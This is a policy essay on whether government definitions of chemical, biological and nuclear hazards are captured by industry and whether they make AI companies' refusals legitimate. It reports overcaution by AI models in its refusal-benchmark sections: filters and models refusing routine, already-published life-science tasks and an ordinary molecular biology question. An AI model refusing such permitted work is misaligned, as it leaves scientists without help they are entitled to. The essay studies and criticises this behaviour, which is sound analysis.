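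There were legitimate reasons to treat providers differently. They would have to follow the Code, and the AI Act expressly allows the AI Office to invite them to help draft it. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain described the arrangement as a possible compromise, in which the Commission gave providers direct access and also included civil society, which the Act did not require. The complaint continued to the end of the process. In late June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access.

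The investigation's clearest case of successful lobbying concerns discrimination. Google and Microsoft used identical wording in their papers to argue that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" should move from the list of risks that providers must assess to an optional list. The third draft made this change.

Nothing similar has come to light for the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) entry. These risks stayed on the mandatory list, and the investigation cites no paper in which a company asked for a narrower or broader version. Companies, governments and biosecurity groups could all support the category, so secret pressure isn't needed to explain it, as with the radio decision of 1927.

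Lobbying could still have weakened the category without changing its wording. A representative of a non-profit said that the industry had pushed back against external evaluation and risk mitigation, though far less than against the copyright rules. The evaluation and mitigation measures determine what a company must do once it has identified a biological risk. The final Code lets companies skip outside testing for a model that is similarly safe to an existing one. This exemption benefits companies, but the investigation came out before the final text and does not trace the exemption's origin.

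The campaigners also criticised the consultants who supported the AI Office during the drafting. Wavestone, the lead firm, had helped introduce Microsoft's Copilot in French companies and received a Microsoft partner award in late 2024. Accenture, which describes itself as a key partner of several large technology companies, had bought the second firm, Intellera. The third member, the Centre for European Policy Studies, had Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft as paying corporate members. In June 2025 the two groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who examines complaints about EU institutions, according to Kroet (2025) in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*.

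These ties matter less if the consultants only arranged meetings. Insiders said the consultants mostly handled logistics and communications, but also reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. Someone who summarises hundreds of comments can affect which arguments the drafters notice. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management who has studied the EU's conflict-of-interest rules, said such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. He wanted to know whether the consultants had declared them and whether the Commission had checked.

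### Institutes, evaluators and staff

The British and American institutes depend on companies for access to models, because their testing agreements are voluntary. An institute that published an embarrassing result, or pressed for a broader definition of dangerous chemistry, might not get early access to the next model. No developer appears to have retaliated in this way. The British institute has announced serious weaknesses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards and still works with both companies, which suggests it has some independence. But if an institute softened a finding to protect its access, the public would probably not find out.

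The same few organisations also advise both governments and developers. SecureBio described its part in the EU's CBRN contract as its second major government contract for biological tests, after an award from the American centre. Anthropic reported results on SecureBio's virology tests in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI included an assessment by SecureBio when it released ChatGPT Agent that July. SecureBio's announcement of the EU contract mentions the American award but not its work with developers.

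SecureBio could face a conflict of interest if it helped the Commission set a threshold that one of its developer clients would then have to meet. A lenient threshold would please the client, but SecureBio exists to reduce biological risks and so might favour a strict one. It has also published refusal rates, some of them very low, for named developers' models, which an organisation anxious to please developers would probably not have done.

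Shared error may be a bigger problem than favouritism. If SecureBio overestimated the danger of a certain kind of laboratory advice, the mistake could enter the American tests, the EU thresholds and the developers' own assessments. Each would seem to confirm the others, although all three relied on the same specialists.

Scale AI, which worked on both WMDP and DualChem, sells data services to AI developers, and Meta bought a 49% stake in the company in 2025. A business nearly half owned by one developer has therefore helped write a test that could influence how officials judge that developer's competitors. DualChem's questions are private, so outsiders cannot easily check whether they favour anyone, though there is no sign that they do.

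People move between these organisations too. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he became chief scientist of the British institute. Paul Christiano, who became head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024, had led research at OpenAI and founded the organisation that METR grew out of. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, later joined Anthropic. Anjali Gopal helped lead the WMDP project before working on Anthropic's data-filtering experiment.

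None of these moves shows that anyone changed a definition to help an employer. Someone who has seen a company's tests from the inside may be better at spotting their weaknesses. The greater risk is that an official who hopes to work for a developer next year has a reason not to antagonise it.

Some of the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues did not consider this a major issue in AI yet. Others expected it to grow once regulation was in force, because few credible leaders on AI policy are both independent of the industry and likely to stay that way. Their best-known example was Cédric O, a former senior French official known as a critic of the technology industry, who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from some of the AI Act's requirements.

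### Security agencies and changes of government

Carpenter and Moss concentrate on industry but accept that other interests can capture regulation. A security agency has an obvious reason to favour a broad definition of hazardous knowledge. Officials would face severe criticism if they left a topic off their list and a model then helped with an attack, but hardly any if the list led a model to refuse a reactor physics student. An agency may also steer attention towards the threats it knows best, or protect secrets that matter more to the agency than to public safety.

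The evidence that companies or security agencies have captured the definitions is weak. The NNSA's indicators are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether they are too broad. The British institute's recent focus on cyber attacks may reflect the government's priorities, or just that AI models have recently become better at hacking.

Political direction is much easier to document in the United States. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* that the Trump administration changed the American institute's mission in 2025 and then chose voluntary review of new models over required tests. In April 2026, the administration hired a director and fired them within days. The replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and the head of NIST, the centre's parent institute, has been acting director since.

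In November, ABC News cited two anonymous former officials as saying that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worried that the White House might alter or mute findings on subjects such as biological weapons to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. It had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Its work on methods still continued in public, with NIST issuing its draft guidance on measuring uplift in November.

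President Trump gave his view in September 2026, at a meeting with the heads of the largest AI companies. Asked whether the participants thought regulation was unnecessary, he said there was a belief in "tremendous self-regulation" and that the Justice Department and the FBI could deal with wrongdoing, according to IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI ‘superintelligence’* (2026). The executives signed a joint commitment to maintain internal controls and hire external auditors. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) found no penalty for breaking this "morally binding" agreement. Companies could apparently choose their own auditors and keep the findings private. The terms TechSpot describes cover models that hack or otherwise misbehave but do not define hazardous knowledge.

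The administration also tried to influence the European definition. In April 2025 the US mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code, but the final Code kept the CBRN category.

An elected government is entitled to change an agency's priorities, so a change of mission is not in itself capture, though it can greatly affect what the agency does. Moss and Carpenter describe a study of American mine safety enforcement, which found that political appointees measurably changed regulators' actions, beyond the mining industry's influence. Someone who looked only at the companies would have misunderstood why enforcement changed. The same mistake could be made about the American centre, where a quieter approach to chemical and biological risks might come from the White House, the companies or both.

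### What the evidence shows

The public interest is the hardest part of Carpenter and Moss's test to establish here. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests taking it from the laws that a legislature has passed. The AI Act aims to protect health and safety while supporting innovation, but it does not specify how much virology a model should withhold. A critic could instead propose that officials restrict a topic only when the harm this prevents outweighs the loss to legitimate users. That standard is open to dispute, as Carpenter and Moss require, but nobody has published good estimates of the harm and the loss, which officials would need to apply it.

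| Case | What the public interest required | Shift away from it | Action that caused the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN entry in the EU Code | Not established | Not shown, as the category stayed mandatory | Not shown |
| Discrimination in the EU Code | Argued by civil society, but disputed | Shown if discrimination belonged on the mandatory list | Plausible, because Google and Microsoft asked for the change |
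| American centre's role in testing | Not established | Less public reporting, but no known change in a CBRN threshold | The administration changed the mission, and the companies' part is unknown |
| NNSA's nuclear indicators | Not established | Cannot be checked, because the list is secret | Not shown |

Discrimination comes closest to meeting the test, but it has another possible explanation. The Act limits systemic risks to those specific to the most advanced capabilities, and much weaker systems can also discriminate. The drafters may have accepted this as a good legal argument, whoever made it.

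Nobody has shown that companies or security agencies have captured the CBRN definitions, partly because the public texts leave so much open. There is no official threshold for companies to push in their favour, and they may prefer that. Shapiro's lower standard supports more suspicion. The EU lets companies set their own risk tiers, American testing is voluntary, and the September agreement apparently lets companies pick their auditors. These arrangements all favour the industry, but they also reflect immature science and, in the United States, the stated policy of an elected president.

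If companies did weaken the EU's rules on CBRN risks, the result would probably be what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture. Providers of the most capable models would still have to assess these risks and justify their safeguards to the AI Office, which is more than most of them would have to do without the Code. That would be a reason to repair the rules rather than abolish them.

### Scarce expertise and ways to limit capture

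Officials have little choice but to work with people who have ties to the industry, because few people understand both pathogens and language models, and companies can usually pay them more than a government can. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to dominant technology companies, which have their own interests. Moss and Carpenter cite the political scientist Nolan McCarty, who showed that regulators' decisions on complex subjects can appear to favour industry even when they are pursuing the public interest, because they need its information. Relying on companies may still serve the public better than banning the activity or leaving it unregulated.

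Companies and governments also depend on each other for knowledge. The government has most of the knowledge about nuclear weapons, and a company has to ask for it. In biology, much of the expertise belongs to universities and public health agencies, so an institute can get a second opinion on a company's view of virology. Independent knowledge of how a particular model behaves is harder to find, because only the developer can provide full access before release.

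Wei and colleagues accept that some industry participation is inevitable and desirable. Their recommendations for limiting its risks include more technical expertise in government and civil society, independent funding, greater transparency and stronger ethics requirements. For hazard definitions, evaluators could publish a list of their developer clients whenever they bid for a government contract. The Commission asked bidders for the drafting contract whether they had a conflict of interest, but outsiders cannot assess answers that are kept private. Governments could also pay for evaluations from public money or a general levy on developers, so that evaluators would not depend on the goodwill of the companies they test.

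Rotation would help with both favouritism and shared error. If a different group of specialists wrote part of each new set of tests, one organisation's blind spots would be less likely to spread to every government and company. Waiting periods could stop officials from moving straight to a developer whose models they had tested. Both measures are hard to sustain when there are so few specialists, and a long waiting period might discourage good candidates from joining an institute. Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, describes a similar difficulty in a policy brief on secondments, which build regulators' expertise but raise concerns about the revolving door.

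Disclosure and rotation do less to counter a shared outlook, because a specialist with no conflict of interest may still see the problem as colleagues do. Moss and Carpenter list appointing "devil's advocates" within agencies as one remedy. In an AI institute, one official could be assigned to argue that a proposed entry is too broad, using evidence from virologists and students whose requests models have refused, while another argued that it would miss a capable attacker. For the nuclear indicators, the advocates would need security clearances and access to the list, which only the NNSA could grant.

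## Whether public involvement makes the restrictions legitimate

Definitions of hazardous knowledge can be free of capture and still not make companies' restrictions legitimate, because the public body that wrote them may have no right to decide what a chemist can learn from an AI model. Conversely, a parliament may be fully entitled to pass a law that companies lobbied hard for.

People who say that government involvement makes the restrictions legitimate may mean that users will accept refusals more readily, or that somebody now has the right to impose them. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) uses the word in the first sense, for an audience's judgment that those in power use it rightfully. It argues that audiences see rules as legitimate when representation is credible, ordinary people can understand the reasons, and "review has teeth". On this view, scientists' complaints about refusals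 are useful to regulators, because resistance can mean that nobody authorised the rule, explained it or offered a way to challenge it.

Acceptance can also rest on a mistake. For example, a virologist might put up with a refusal because she wrongly assumes that government testers approved it. Many people might also dislike a rule that is sound and lawful. Polls can measure whether people accept a restriction, but judging whether anyone had the right to impose it requires knowing where that right could come from.

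### Where a right to decide could come from

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf, in *Governing in Europe* (1999), distinguished two sources of legitimacy. The first is consent and representation. People have reason to respect a rule if they, or representatives they can vote out, took part in making it. The second is good results. A government can also justify its position by solving problems that citizens could not solve alone. In 2013 Vivien Schmidt, another political scientist, added a third source, fair and open procedure. This concerns what happens between the vote and the result, such as whether officials are competent and accountable, whether outsiders can see what they do, and whether the people affected get a hearing. She argued that bad procedure can discredit both representation and results, but that good procedure cannot make up for missing representation or bad results.

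A definition of hazardous knowledge can easily be either well drawn or open to public scrutiny without being both. Nuclear specialists working in secret might write an excellent list that almost nobody could inspect. A parliament might vote openly for a ban on virology so broad that it delayed vaccines.

The philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an authority is normally justified if people who follow its instructions act better on the reasons they already have than they would by working things out for themselves. Suppose a developer wants to avoid helping anyone build a nuclear weapon but cannot tell an alarming question about reactor fuel from an ordinary one. The developer would do better to follow a list from the NNSA than to guess. On Raz's view, the agency then has some authority over the developer on this subject, and its list should replace the developer's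 own judgment there.

This kind of authority varies from person to person. Raz's example is an expert pharmacologist, who may not be subject to the government's authority on drug safety. A virologist with 20 years in influenza research might make the same claim about an official list of virology topics. Raz later added that authority is legitimate only where getting the matter right is more important than deciding for oneself. That condition is easier to accept as met for nuclear weapons than for a scientist's choice of reading.

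Stephen Darwall, another philosopher, objected that a person can have every reason to follow an expert's instructions without owing the expert obedience. If he is right, the NNSA's knowledge makes its list good advice, but any right to impose the list has to come from another source, such as a statute.

### The argument in four premises

Those who think government involvement passes public authority on to a company's refusals need an argument something like this:

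1. The public body has authority over this hazard.
2. Its definition is specific enough to settle what companies restrict.
3. The company applies that definition and goes no wider.
4. The people affected can know the definition and contest it.

Therefore, the restriction carries public authority.

If the first premise fails, the public body has no authority to pass on. If the second or third fails, the company has made some of the decisions itself, and the public body's authority does not cover those decisions. The fourth premise is more open to dispute, because governments keep many secrets that citizens still have to respect.

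### Authority over the hazard

The NNSA has a strong claim, because the Atomic Energy Act gives it legal authority and few people outside the weapons programme could match its knowledge. But the Act covers restricted data, and many conversations about nuclear subjects concern published physics. The agency has expertise in that physics but no legal control over it, which is the situation Darwall had in mind.

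The EU's claim to legitimacy rests more on representation. The European Parliament and the member states' governments passed the AI Act, but appointed experts wrote the CBRN entry, so its link to voters is less direct. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* recommends making AI rules in institutions that a society already recognises as authoritative, and a parliament fits that description much better than a voluntary agreement between an agency and a company.

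Arguments from representation don't cover everyone whose question is refused. A company that runs one filter worldwide may decline a question from a virologist in Nairobi because of a European law, or flag a student in Mumbai because of an American list. Neither person could vote for the legislators responsible, so consent could not justify the restriction to them. Good results still could, because both are safer if the restriction prevents an attack.

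The British and American AI institutes have the weakest claim, because they test models with the developers' permission and cannot forbid a release. At most they have the standing of a respected adviser. Even that is in some doubt for the American centre, which PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes as an independent division of the Commerce Department, because officials were asked to report informally to the White House. People who think authority comes from elections might welcome the change, but those who think it comes from expertise probably would not.

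Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, says in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) that the public needs to know that someone is reviewing the most powerful models for serious national security risks. Bettelheim and Owens also report growing calls for the government to set safety standards in place of voluntary consultations. A law setting such standards would strengthen the first premise for the American centre, but it would not by itself make the centre's definitions more specific.

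### How much the definitions settle

The EU entry does not settle whether a model should explain the laboratory methods behind the influenza review. An institute's test can measure a model's knowledge of virology without settling what the model should refuse. The nuclear indicators are much more detailed, but Anthropic chose the score at which its classifier flags a conversation.

Vague rules can still have authority. Drivers and doctors must take reasonable care, even though no statute lists every careless act. But courts make that duty more specific over time by deciding cases and publishing their reasons. The EU's AI Office could do the same for "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" if it published decisions on companies' biological thresholds. If it settles those questions in private talks, the rule will stay as vague to the public as it was in July 2025.

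Raj Panjabi (2026), a former White House biosecurity official, suggests a way to be specific without listing topics. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, he recalls an alert in 2023 that H5N1 bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. His team had already agreed that sustained spread between people would be their signal to act, so he could advise against briefing the president immediately. He wants similar triggers for AI, each paired with a response agreed in advance. One trigger would be evidence that somebody without advanced biological training used a model to overcome experimental problems that previously required expert judgment. He argues that independent evaluators should test models for such evidence before release.

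Panjabi complains that the voluntary accord AI companies signed with President Trump this autumn largely leaves them to decide when a risk is serious enough to act on. His triggers would take some of that decision from the companies. However, a model answering a dangerous question would not by itself set off any of the triggers, so companies would still choose which individual items to restrict.

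### Refusals that go beyond the public definitions

A company whose restrictions were no broader than the EU category would refuse only help that could significantly assist an attacker or contribute to an accident. An analysis that biologists have already published should rarely give that much help. In two tests from 2026, however, some models often refused such work.

In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 61 routine tasks adapted from published life-science research and 46 fictional tasks with a concealed hazard. One routine task called for small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, which resembles work on antivenoms. Across 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than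 the hazardous ones.

Most refusals came from filters that blocked the request before the model could reason about it. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, the company's filter blocked 40% of routine tasks and the model itself refused 4%. Models that refused more routine tasks also refused more hazardous ones, with a correlation of 0.91. Wintermute and colleagues think the filters reacted to wording, since ordinary research on disease often uses words like "pathogen". When agents got to examine the biology, they occasionally spotted hazards they had otherwise missed, though too few requests got past the filters to be sure how much this helps.

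These refusal rates may overstate the problem. Wintermute and colleagues acknowledge that the routine tasks were not perfectly safe and that developers may reasonably set different standards for them. The two private firms that led the work, American Wetware and LatchBio, may also have a commercial interest in AI agents that can do biology without interruption. But if a model refuses to apply a method that a journal has already published, the company is applying a stricter standard than the journal did, and no public definition requires it to do so.

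*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) compared how often models refused protein-design prompts, using categories taken partly from public lists. Its 47 sets each contain three prompts that differ only in the target protein. A target counted as dual-use if it came from an organism on the American select agent list or one that requires the highest level of laboratory containment, or if a public database marked it as a toxin. In May 2026, refusal rates on the same prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across 19 models.

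The odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high through Anthropic's service as through others. If public definitions were settling these cases, companies would presumably differ much less. A provider's home region did not predict how often its models refused, although only one model in the test was European. The test took place before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August, so a later one might find more agreement among companies.

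Refusing more often did not make a model better at telling risky prompts from harmless ones. xAI's Grok 4.20 was best at telling them apart but ranked only seventh for how often it refused. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions at telling them apart and was no better at catching dual-use prompts, so its additional refusals probably fell mostly on less risky requests. Even the dual-use prompts included legitimate research, because a protein that binds to a toxin can be the start of a treatment. The officials who wrote the select agent list also did not intend it as a list of forbidden questions.

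SecureBio's results are more reassuring. Marshall and colleagues found that most of their 52 models answered the large majority of benign biology questions, and concluded that models can refuse more strictly in high-risk areas without blocking biology more widely. The results probably differ because SecureBio used benign questions that its specialists thought any model should answer, while the other two tests used research tasks, many of them close to dangerous subjects. Virologists may therefore run into the filters much more often than microbiology students do.

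Individual scientists describe such refusals too. In September 2026, Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick asked several models how a soap-like plant compound helps remove human DNA from patient samples so that sequencing can detect the microbes. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered, and Quick, a specialist in the subject, rated two of the open-weight models' answers above Opus 5's. They asked only one question, and Claude's filters can be erratic. In one week, Opus refused a test prompt about DNA structure but freely discussed the genomes of disease-causing viruses.

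There is less evidence about chemists, and nobody appears to have published how often models refuse questions about ordinary laboratory chemistry. In Scale AI's DualChem test, models often answered a chemistry question after recognising that it was dual-use, so chemists may meet fewer refusals than virologists do.

Companies also decide which scientists to trust. Bettelheim and Owens report that Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people had used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. According to Panjabi, one case concerned a researcher studying how H5N1 adapts to mammals, a topic close to that of the influenza review, and the company banned the accounts involved. Anthropic acknowledged that intent is hard to judge, and it associated the cases with state actors who routinely evade its access controls. The company may well have been right to act, but no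 public definition settles which researchers a model may help with this subject, and neither source mentions a public body that reviewed the bans.

No public body appears to measure how much these restrictions hinder legitimate scientists. The EU Code does not require companies to count the ordinary requests they refuse. Neither the British institute's study of protein models nor DualChem estimated how many biologists or chemists lose time or give up a line of work.

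The restrictions are hard to defend by their results because nobody can observe any attacks they prevent. Their burden on scientists would be much easier to measure. An institute could collect real requests from working scientists, submit them to the leading models every few months and publish the refusal rates.

### What people can know and contest

The three public definitions differ in how much they reveal, but none gives a refused scientist a way to object.

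| Definition | What anyone can read | What only insiders see | Route for a refused scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU category | The Code and, at most, summaries of companies' reports | The refusal topics that companies report to the AI Office | None designed for excessive refusals |
| Institutes' tests | Some methods and results | Classified tests, private questions and many findings | None, because companies decide what to refuse |
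| Nuclear indicators | A general description of the list's purpose | The list itself | None, and a user may never learn of a flag |

People who want to check the definitions on scientists' behalf have similar trouble. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) finds that civil society groups lack the data and documents they need to independently audit high-risk AI systems under the EU AI Act. The Act treats those systems as a separate category, but the same groups cannot read companies' full CBRN reports either. In the United States, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

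There are good reasons to keep part of a definition secret. An attacker who had the nuclear indicators could rephrase each question until it no longer matched. The attacker could also see which lines of enquiry weapons specialists take seriously and drop the others. Nobody can withdraw a list once it is on the internet. If a secret entry turns out to be too broad, officials can narrow it later without having helped an attacker.

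Public bodies can correct a mistake in the list of indicators only if they hear about it, and the physicists most likely to spot one cannot read the list. If Anthropic's classifier flagged far more than the indicators required, the secrecy would also keep users from knowing, and the company could attribute every flag to the government.

Secret lists are also a problem for Raz's theory, because people can follow an instruction only if they can find out what it is. The indicators can guide Anthropic, which can read them, but they do not help a nuclear engineering student who cannot see them act on her own reasons. If the NNSA has authority over what she may learn, that authority needs another basis, such as the state's duty to prevent a nuclear attack.

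The case for secrecy is much weaker for the more general parts of a definition. Publishing the category "biological weapons" does not help an attacker. Governments have published lists of dangerous chemicals and organisms for decades, because companies and laboratories cannot obey rules they have not read. A threshold can usually be public too, since the kind of attacker and the amount of help it specifies reveal little about how to make a weapon. Individual items are the hardest to publish safely, especially when they draw on classified knowledge.

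Keeping the list secret also protects less when a model refuses openly. Anyone can ask a model several hundred questions and note which ones it declines, as SecureBio did. A determined attacker could therefore learn part of the list, while honest users would learn very little because they see only their own refusals. The nuclear classifier is harder to probe this way because it can flag a conversation without the user noticing.

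In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), the political theorist Dennis Thompson argued that officials may keep a policy's contents secret only if citizens or their representatives can decide openly whether the secrecy is justified. By this standard, the NNSA could keep its indicators secret if Congress had debated whether a secret list should influence how companies monitor conversations with AI models. Congress debated nuclear secrecy when it passed the Atomic Energy Act, but that was decades before AI chatbots were in public use.

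The agency and Anthropic could keep the list secret and still publish who reviewed the indicators, when they were last revised and how often the classifier flags students by mistake. Physicists with security clearances but no part in the project could examine the entries and say publicly whether they found them too broad.

### Executive Order 14409

The American government's programme for testing AI models' hacking abilities is much more secretive. It concerns cyber attacks and does not define any CBRN hazard, but it is an example of a government definition whose test, threshold and rules are all hidden from outsiders.

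President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic intelligence, makes that determination after consulting other officials. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order does not authorise mandatory licensing and creates no rights that anyone could enforce in court.

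The Congressional Research Service noted in July that the order does not define a covered frontier model. The administration completed the voluntary framework around the start of August, but a White House official gave no immediate details of the metrics or how the government would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). People briefed at the White House told Axios that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but not open models, and that it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" (*Scoop*, 2026).

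The White House planned to share the details of its AI framework only with companies in the process, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The order had not required this secrecy. It classified the benchmarking and the threshold but not the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" (Fortune, 2026). Stan (2026) observed in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the large companies had read the rules, while open-source developers had mostly missed the preview. A coalition from the left and the right wanted the government to publish the rules.

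The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News. By then the non-profit Protect Democracy had sued for its text under the Freedom of Information Act. Writing for the group, Allen (2026) argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release their products, without oversight from Congress or the public. This overstates the government's formal power, because the framework is voluntary, but a company that wants to stay on good terms with the government may not feel free to decline.

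The lawsuit has produced very little so far. The White House science office released 132 pages in September, with nearly everything blacked out. Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) includes images of the pages. On 30 October, the government refused to release the framework itself, despite an agreement with the group in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The government withheld 30 records, including the seven-page framework, on grounds that included national security, privileged deliberations and confidential commercial information, according to the summary of the refusal letter in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026).

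The public can read the EU category and argue about what "significantly" means. The cyber framework is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether its threshold is too high or too low, or whether officials apply it equally to every company. Some of this secrecy is probably necessary, since a detailed hacking test could help hackers. The need to keep the whole framework secret is less clear, since much of it should concern procedures such as confidentiality and the selection of partners.

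The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a proposal Mingyan Liu wrote in October, also objects to the NSA director's role. Liu reads the order as having the director both set the standard and judge by it, with no outside expert to catch errors. The order shares the work on the benchmark among several departments, but the others are only consulted on the final determination.

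Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already work on classified projects in secure facilities, and because their agreements with the government restrict outside work, they do not depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for who can be a trusted partner. Liu accepts that the extra step would take time and money but considers this manageable.

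The proposal would make the assessors independent of the companies, but less independent of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would appoint them and is a major source of their funding. A similar check on the nuclear indicators would have the same problem, because many of the scientists best able to judge them work at laboratories that the NNSA funds. Adding a few university physicists with clearances would help. So would letting the assessors publish how many entries they disagreed with, since the public would learn little more from an entirely secret review than from the original list.

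### Whether companies need public authority at all

This matters only if a company needs public authority to refuse requests, and many people would say it doesn't. A publisher can turn down a manuscript about pathogens, and a chemist can decline to answer a stranger's question, without permission from any government. A model is its developer's product, and users who dislike its answers can go elsewhere, as Constantinides and Quick could. The huge differences between models' refusal rates suggest that users have a real choice. On this view, a company that consults the NNSA is taking sensible advice about a decision it was already entitled to make.

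The usual reply is that AI developers have much more influence than a publisher or a chemist. A manuscript rejected by one publisher can go to another, but a developer's filter applies to every conversation it covers, and only a few companies build the most capable models. Scientists increasingly use these models to run long chains of analysis. Weidener and colleagues point out that in protein design, a refusal at any step ends the whole process, so a laboratory's choice of model can determine which research it is able to do.

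Scientists cannot always switch easily to another company's model. Their laboratory may have built its software around one model, or their employer may forbid the alternatives. Public definitions of hazardous knowledge could reduce their choice further. If every leading company adopted the same official list, a scientist refused by one would probably be refused by all of them, and the freedom to switch would do little to justify the restrictions.

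This reply shows that large developers owe their users something, but perhaps something less than public authority. Universities and hospitals also have considerable power over people, and they answer for it by publishing rules, giving reasons and hearing appeals, without having to claim that each decision is the state's. An AI company could likewise publish the kinds of request it refuses, tell users which rule applied, and let a verified scientist ask a person to review a refusal. Wintermute and colleagues make the related argument that a consumer chatbot and a platform for verified life scientists should have different standards. Published rules, reasons and appeals are probably a reasonable standard for refusals that rest on the company's own judgment, and companies could meet most of it without government help.

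A company that cites the government to justify a refusal has more to prove, because it is asking users to accept the refusal as a public decision. It would have to show which public body made that decision and that its filter blocks only what that body chose to restrict. In biology and chemistry, no company could currently show this for most of its refusals. Anthropic could show part of it for nuclear weapons, but only to people whom the NNSA allows to read the list.
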